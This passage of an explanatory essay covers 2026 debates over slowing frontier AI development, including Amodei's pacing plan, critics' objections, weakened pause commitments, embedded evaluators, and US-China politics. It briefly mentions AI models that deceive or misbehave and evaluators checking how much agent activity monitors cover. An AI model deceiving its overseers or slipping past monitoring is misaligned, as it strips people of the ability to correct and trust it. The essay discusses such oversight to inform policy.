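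He thinks a slowdown would have been nearly useless in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if researchers gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

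Here the head of a company that would have to slow down takes the view that control works only alongside slower development. The statement also implies that six weeks is a small start, since gaining one year would take almost nine such delays.

Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, shared standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

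In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

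The November essay proposes a law to make the plan binding. Regulators could block the training or internal use of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable, and companies could not pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Although Amodei rejects a pause, the threshold rule would act like one whenever safety work fell behind.

He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help develop its successors. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave 30 days in which the newest model could speed up work on the next, and a 60-day wait would leave 60. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would leave 106. Older models could keep helping throughout. Anthropic's version would also exempt safety and security work, so its effect depends a lot on how the company classifies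 its research.

### The missing safety case

Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposed law. His main objection, on his blog thezvi, is that Amodei asserts that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes this, how the company would find out that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. Mowshowitz asks for a much better safety case.

The objection matters because even a sincere promise to stop works only if the company notices the evidence of danger that should trigger it. METR had doubts about its ability to do so when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report.

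Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The worry about authoritarian states is an argument against pausing alone. Alexander mocks the confusion between the two in a dialogue where, each time the supporter proposes a mutual, verifiable pause, the opponent replies that America must not pause unilaterally. Amodei hasn't said whether he would support a mutual pause, but he may well oppose one, because his other reasons for not pausing, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply.

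It also matters which mistake would be worse. Stopping for too long would do real harm, and Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But people can end an unnecessary pause, whereas they may not be able to recover from a catastrophe. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a one-year pause would remove one of those years. The pause would forgo 1% of the total, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. Counting only people who would otherwise enjoy 40 years of benefits, the threshold is 2.5 points.

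This crude calculation ignores the chance that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful country, and it assumes that people would use the time well. But if Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the risk is more than a few percent, then on his own premises the world should accept a much longer delay than six weeks.

Others doubt that the companies mean it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that it would be convenient for Anthropic if its competitors paused while its own revenue kept coming in. The delay since then slightly weakens Giansiracusa's doubt, because Anthropic did put off something it wanted to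 do. Motives also matter less than whether anyone can check the result.

Pacing also has a practical problem. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, so it is hard to tell whether a company has slowed down. He still preferred pacing to a pause. A pause is at least simpler to define, because it is clear whether a training run has started.

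### Promises to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI had both made firmer promises before 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It loosened parts of the policy over the following years. For example, it had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level, in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

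In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would not be safer if one company stopped while the others raced on.

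OpenAI changed its policy earlier, in April 2025. The previous policy did not allow it to release any model above "medium" risk. According to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, the new policy allowed high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and left open releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, though he welcomed the effort put into the update.

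Each change is understandable for a single company. But if every company may lower its standards to match a competitor, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them. It can do so without causing a disaster, just by releasing a model and facing no consequences.

Kaplan's reasoning also supports a coordinated pause, since his objection is to stopping alone. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a related point in September, saying that you can't do safety from second place (Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Amodei is less absolute in his essay. He thinks the race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, even for a company that isn't in the lead.

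The companies still stopped several times in 2026, after weakening their promises to do so. Amodei also points out, in his reply to Nathan Calvin on thezvi, that Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while it built safeguards against hacking. He estimates that the delay used up much of a lead of several months. The companies have therefore shown restraint under the weaker policies, but that restraint is now voluntary. A fast-growing company can withstand a stop of a few weeks. Nobody knows whether either company would choose to stop for a year, which is the kind of decision binding promises are meant for.

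### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He would have the evaluators report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and help assess a model's alignment during training.

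Both policies need this kind of access. To check control, an evaluator could measure what share of agents' activity the monitors cover and how quickly staff respond to alerts. To check a delay like Anthropic's, the evaluator could compare the training schedule before and after, and confirm that the computing power did not go to a similar run under another name. During the 14-day wait, it could check how the new model was being used. An outsider who visits once to review a finished report can do little of this.

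Continuing access would also help with the gap between assessments. Anthropic finished two models before METR's November review, and an evaluator already inside the company could have begun examining them during training.

OpenAI made the same commitment after Anthropic did. But Mowshowitz thinks the promise has not been fully kept in practice, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and annoying. Evaluators are also scarce. ChinaTalk's hosts talked of METR's "monopoly on trust", meaning that people would believe hardly anyone else in this role. If METR made a mistake or grew too close to the companies, few others could correct it.

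Evaluators who depend on an invitation also have little power. Anthropic can still redact METR's findings and withdraw its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, which is much of the reason they are effective. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block a model. Mowshowitz supports the idea of requiring audits, but warns that a reluctant company could satisfy the wording of such rules while ignoring their purpose.

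Even compulsory evaluators could report only on the companies they work in. They could show each American company that its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace, which would remove some of the pressure that weakened the earlier promises. But Chinese companies would remain unchecked by these evaluators unless China admitted them too.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government has been willing to restrict particular models. In June 2026, because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Such a request limits access to a model without limiting what the company trains next.

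President Trump has refused to go further, telling reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. In the same week, he agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the resulting hotline for reporting incidents and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration therefore accepts some of the measures that pacing would need but rejects the slowdown itself.

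Amodei's September essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. China's government responded by dismissing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's feature, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. A year earlier David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had used nearly the same word when he accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

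Amodei's plan gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit China's chip supply. He thinks the controls let democracies negotiate from strength and slow down without losing their lead, but Chinese leaders could easily see the plan as an attempt to make that lead permanent. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that calls for a slowdown had little force while both governments had such strong reasons to keep going. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits only once the possible consequences had become serious enough.
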